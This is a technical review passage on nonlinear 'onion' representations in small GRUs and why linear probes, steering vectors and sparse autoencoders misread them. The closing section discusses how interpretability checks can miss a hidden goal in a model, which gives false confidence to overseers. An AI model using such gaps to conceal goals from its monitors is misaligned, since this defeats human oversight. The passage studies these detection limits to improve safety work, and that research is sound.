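For the trained GRUs, the evidence against the first claim is experimental. The conditions in the first row also matter, because the onion code counts as linear under some definitions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) requires the hidden state to be a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by its strength, with only a limited number of strengths above zero. It also says that features should be accessible from the hidden state. The toy onion model fits this description with 30 features, one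 per token. For the sequence A, B, C, the strengths are 1, 0.4 and 0.16, and a linear probe can read all three.

The paper also proves that if the features occur in every combination, any dictionary (set of feature vectors) smaller than the true one must use at least twice as many features for some input. This theorem doesn't cover the repeat task, because two tokens never share a position. A dictionary of 270 token-position pairs needs nine features to describe a nine-token sequence, and a dictionary of 30 tokens never needs more than nine. The 30-token dictionary is therefore smaller without needing more features, but the order of the sequence is then encoded in the strengths of the features.

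In Anthropic's updates, Olah expected most interpretability work to adapt easily to multidimensional features such as circles. Features that broke the rules of addition and scaling would be more serious, and would reopen questions such as how to interpret a network's weights. A weight in a linear code can describe how strongly one feature affects the next layer. An onion GRU applies the same weight to B wherever B is in the sequence, but the weight's effect on the output depends on which tokens the network has already removed.

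Smith, by contrast, already thought the strong form was probably false, and argued that sparse autoencoders could be useful even if it was. Smith's view fits the present evidence better. Olah's questions are unresolved again for the small GRUs, but researchers don't yet have results that require them to reconsider those questions for language models.

### Are large language models linear in practice?

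The clearest onion codes appeared in GRUs with hidden states of only 48 or 64 numbers, and only when those networks received their own outputs. The code also requires the network to recall tokens in a fixed order, whereas a language model may need any earlier fact at any time. Geiger and colleagues, who discuss the onion networks, wrote in 2025 that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly.

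That statement still appears to hold. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) reports a nonlinear causal feature in two pretrained chat models, but found it with a flexible learned map. Such maps can also match algorithms to networks with random weights. Of the six papers that Lee and colleagues classify as counterexamples, four describe circles or spirals, which a linear probe can usually read.

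*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that intervening on linear subspaces of Llama 3.1 70B had causal effects in tasks such as naming antonyms and capitals. Results like this make it more plausible that large models represent features linearly in practice, but they cannot reveal features that linear methods missed.

Csordás and colleagues make the main argument for transfer, which is that large models store far more features than their hidden states have dimensions. Olah reports that a sparse autoencoder extracted 13 million features from one of Anthropic's models, and estimates that the model has at least a hundred times as many.

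The total number of features matters less than this argument implies. Garg and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of dimensions needed for linear decoding, and this bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 13 million features to 1.3 billion raises the bound by about 28%.

The number of features active at once matters more. Doubling the size of the hidden state roughly doubles how many active features a nonlinear decoder can handle, but raises the number for a linear decoder by only about 40%. So a model that needs very many features at once could gain from a nonlinear code if it has enough steps to decode it.

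Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant and a nonlinear activation function to a linear probe, which makes it much like a single neuron in the next layer, does not significantly increase the number of features it can handle. Peeling takes one step per token, so a transformer that needed the whole list at once would have to use several layers to decode it.

### Why does training favour linear codes?

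The need to read features in one step is also the usual explanation for why networks encode features linearly. But it applies only to the features the next step uses, which may not be all the features the network stores. An onion GRU meets this need by making one token at a time linearly readable.

Theoretical results about the last layer have the same gap. Lee and colleagues point out that the main proofs of linear structure cover only the hidden state just before the output, which the model maps linearly to next-token scores, and do not extend to earlier layers.

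In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied how linear structure develops during training. Each input has a shape (square or circle) and a colour (red or blue). They take the vector from the average hidden state for red circles to the average for red squares, and compare it with the corresponding vector for blue. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, α, is 1 when shape has the same direction for both colours.

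For a two-layer network without nonlinearities, they solved the whole course of training exactly. At the end of training,

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ measures how strongly the inputs encode the exclusive-or of shape and colour, relative to shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the outputs the network must produce. If the network has to report shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α reaches 1 whatever the inputs look like. If νₓ is 0.25 and ν_y is 1, α reaches only 1/3. Linear structure therefore depends on the data and the task, and also increases with depth.

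But in a deep convolutional network trained on images of three-dimensional shapes, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. Yang and colleagues also prove that two common nonlinearities reduce α, so values are more linear in this sense before these nonlinearities than after them. They found evidence of this in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing the nonlinearity helped linear probes generalise.

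A high α does not rule out an onion code. In the toy model, changing the second token from B to A adds 0.4(A − B) to the hidden state whatever the first token is. The second token therefore has an α of exactly 1, but no linear probe can read it, because the first token varies along the same direction. Yang and colleagues assume the directions for their two concepts are perpendicular. Their theory explains how one concept gets a consistent direction, but not why different concepts get different directions.

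Avoiding interference is a plausible reason for a network to give concepts separate directions. Suppose every feature vector has length 1 and no two have a dot product above 0.05 in absolute value. Nine active features can then shift the score of an absent feature by at most 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates present features from absent ones. In the toy onion model, a stray contribution of 0.01 along B's direction outweighs any token stored at position 7 or later, and misreading one token can cause errors in the rest. Many components of a language model add to the same hidden state, so small stray contributions are hard to avoid. Csordás and colleagues do not report whether noise during training would push small GRUs towards a linear code.

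### What would standard tools report on an onion state?

The toy model's state for the sequence A, B, C is A + 0.4B + 0.16C. Suppose again that the 30 token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1.

A linear probe for the first token would correctly output A. A linear probe for the second token would also output A, if trained on all three-token sequences to give the right answer a high probability. The 30 tokens are interchangeable in this task, so training makes each token's score rise with its own coefficient at the same rate. The first token always has the largest coefficient, so it always gets the highest score. The probe would therefore be right only when the first two tokens are the same, which happens one time in 30, no better than guessing. Other weights could do somewhat better, but a researcher seeing this result might well conclude that the network had stored only the first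 token.

A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to the hidden state to strengthen a feature. A common way to get one for "C at position 2" is to average the states of all sequences with C in that position and subtract the average of all states. In the toy model this gives 0.4C, apart from a small shift that is the same for every token and does not affect the output. Adding multiples of 0.4C to the state for A, B, C has these effects:

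| Strength | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A + 0.4B + 0.16C | A, B, C |
| 1 | A + 0.4B + 0.56C | A, C, B |
| 2 | A + 0.4B + 0.96C | A, C, C |
| 2.5 | A + 0.4B + 1.16C | C, A, A |

At normal strength, the vector puts C in second place but pushes B into third. Twice the strength happens to give A, C, C, the intended result. At 2.5 times the strength, the added vector equals the code for C at position 1, and C moves to the front. Researchers usually treat strength as the amount of a feature to add, but here it also determines which positions change. The onion edit avoids this problem by also subtracting the old token.

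An ideal sparse autoencoder would rewrite the same state as token A with strength 1, token B with strength 0.4 and token C with strength 0.16. This description is correct, but none of its features means "B at position 2". *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that each type of autoencoder can find only features arranged in a particular way. Two common types, ReLU and JumpReLU, require linearly separable features, and the paper cites onion features as evidence that features aren't always linearly separable.

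Another type of sparse autoencoder, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and can separate them only if they differ in angle. It would not separate the positions either, because B points in the same direction at positions 1 and 2. Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder called SpaDE to find features that the other types miss. However, no published study appears to have trained any sparse autoencoder on the onion GRUs.

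Sparse autoencoders may also drop the later tokens, because their training balances accuracy against the number of active features. In a sequence of nine different tokens, the last six contribute only 0.4% of the squared length of the toy model's state, so an autoencoder could leave them out and still reconstruct the other 99.6%.

Curved codes cause a different problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that when a concept lies on a curved surface, an autoencoder may split it among several features, each covering one patch of the surface. This could explain why learned features differ between training runs and why steering with a single feature often works badly. In an onion code, one feature would instead combine information about several positions.

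### Could a method that extracts one component at a time find the code?

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder that uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that finds the dictionary vector closest to the hidden state, subtracts that vector's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. The paper argues that this method can extract features that a network embeds nonlinearly.

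Matching pursuit, using the toy model's token vectors as its dictionary, would recover the sequence A, B, C in the right order but fail on A, B, B. After removing A, it would find 0.56B and subtract all of it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the remainder after each step is perpendicular to the vector just removed, so nothing along B is left for the next step. The toy model's decoder subtracts only 0.4B, which leaves 0.16B for the second B.

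Matching pursuit would therefore list the tokens in order of first appearance but leave out repeats. About three quarters of random nine-token sequences in the repeat task contain at least one repeat.

The strengths would still identify each token's set of positions. In three-token sequences, B's strength can take only eight values: 0, 0.16, 0.4, 0.56, 1, 1.16, 1.4 and 1.56. A plot of the strengths from either matching pursuit or an accurate ordinary autoencoder would show separate levels instead of a continuous range. That would be a reason to suspect a code based on magnitude, and to try subtracting vectors at fixed scales as the onion probe does. The levels would probably be less distinct in a trained GRU, where token vectors can overlap and each channel can have its own scale.

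### What follows when a probe finds nothing?

Many researchers rely on the linear representation hypothesis without testing it. Lee and colleagues list nearly 40 papers that use it to justify linear probes, sparse autoencoders or steering vectors. The assumption does little harm when a method succeeds, because researchers can check the success on new data. It is riskier when a safety claim depends on a method finding nothing, as when a developer concludes that a model has no hidden goal because no probe can detect one. Barez and colleagues name false confidence from partial understanding as one risk of using interpretability for safety.

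The onion GRUs show that this kind of inference can fail badly. At size 64, the linear and multilayer probes recovered almost none of the sequences that the networks could reproduce. Csordás and colleagues conclude that researchers who hope to certify models as safe should not limit themselves to methods that assume linearity.

No one has established a case in a large language model where a linear probe missed a variable because no natural choice of target made its encoding linear. When researchers later worked out why a linear search had failed, the usual reason was that they had chosen the wrong target. A failed probe is still some evidence that the information is absent, especially if the same kind of probe finds comparable information in the same model, but it is too weak to support a safety claim on its own.

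A model's behaviour provides a partial check on probes. If its outputs depend on a fact about its input, its hidden states must carry information about that fact, even if every probe misses it. But this check cannot detect a goal that has not yet affected the model's outputs.
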